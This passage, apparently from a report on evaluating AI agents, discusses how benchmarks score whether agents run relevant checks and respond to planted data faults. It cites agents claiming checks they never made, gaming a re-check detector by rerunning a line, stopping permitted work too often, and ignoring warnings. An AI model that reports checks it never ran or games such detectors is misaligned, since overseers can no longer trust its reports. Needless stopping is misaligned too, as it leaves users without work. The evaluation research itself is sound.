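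Agents would gain less from running checks by rote if the score counted whether each check was relevant and how the agent responded to the result. A check is relevant if it could expose the planted fault. If the training and test files share rows, for example, only comparing the two files would earn credit. Evaluators can also vary the planted faults so that no fixed set of checks is enough.

The response is what the agent does with the result. It corresponds to remarking on the fault, acting on it and reporting it in the five levels for scoring a known fault. DiscRun-Bench already scores an agent's repaired data separately from its warnings. Runs on the clean copies help show which responses the fault caused.

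Many agents appear to fail by not responding to signs of an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs by teams of agents and found that in 72% of them, something earlier in the record contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Agents therefore ignored a warning in around 63% of the failures, and a score based only on whether agents looked, not on how they responded, might have counted some of those runs as careful.

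If only responses to faults are rewarded, an agent can score well by objecting to everything, so the clean copies have to count too. Peng and colleagues also ran their agents with a prompt that explicitly allowed them to stop when the data didn't justify continuing. The top-ranked agent's correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82% to 67% where it should have continued. Claude Fable 5.1 improved from 17% to 44% on the first kind of decision and stayed at 81% on the second. A score that counted only justified stops would not have shown this difference.

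An agent can also claim a check that it never made. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes a detector that counts a calculation as re-checked only if the agent runs the same expression again. If the agent only writes a phrase such as "double-check", the detector records a claim. However, an agent could satisfy this rule by running the same line twice, and the detector would miss a better check that reached the result by a different calculation.

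Scoring relevance and response takes more judgement than scoring a list of commands, and people don't always agree on the scores. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), human raters agreed less about whether an agent's process was correct (a kappa of 0.45) than about whether the agent had achieved the goal (0.57). Planted faults make scoring easier because the evaluator knows in advance which checks could find the fault and what a sensible repair would be. On a company's own data, a reviewer would have to decide both from the run record.
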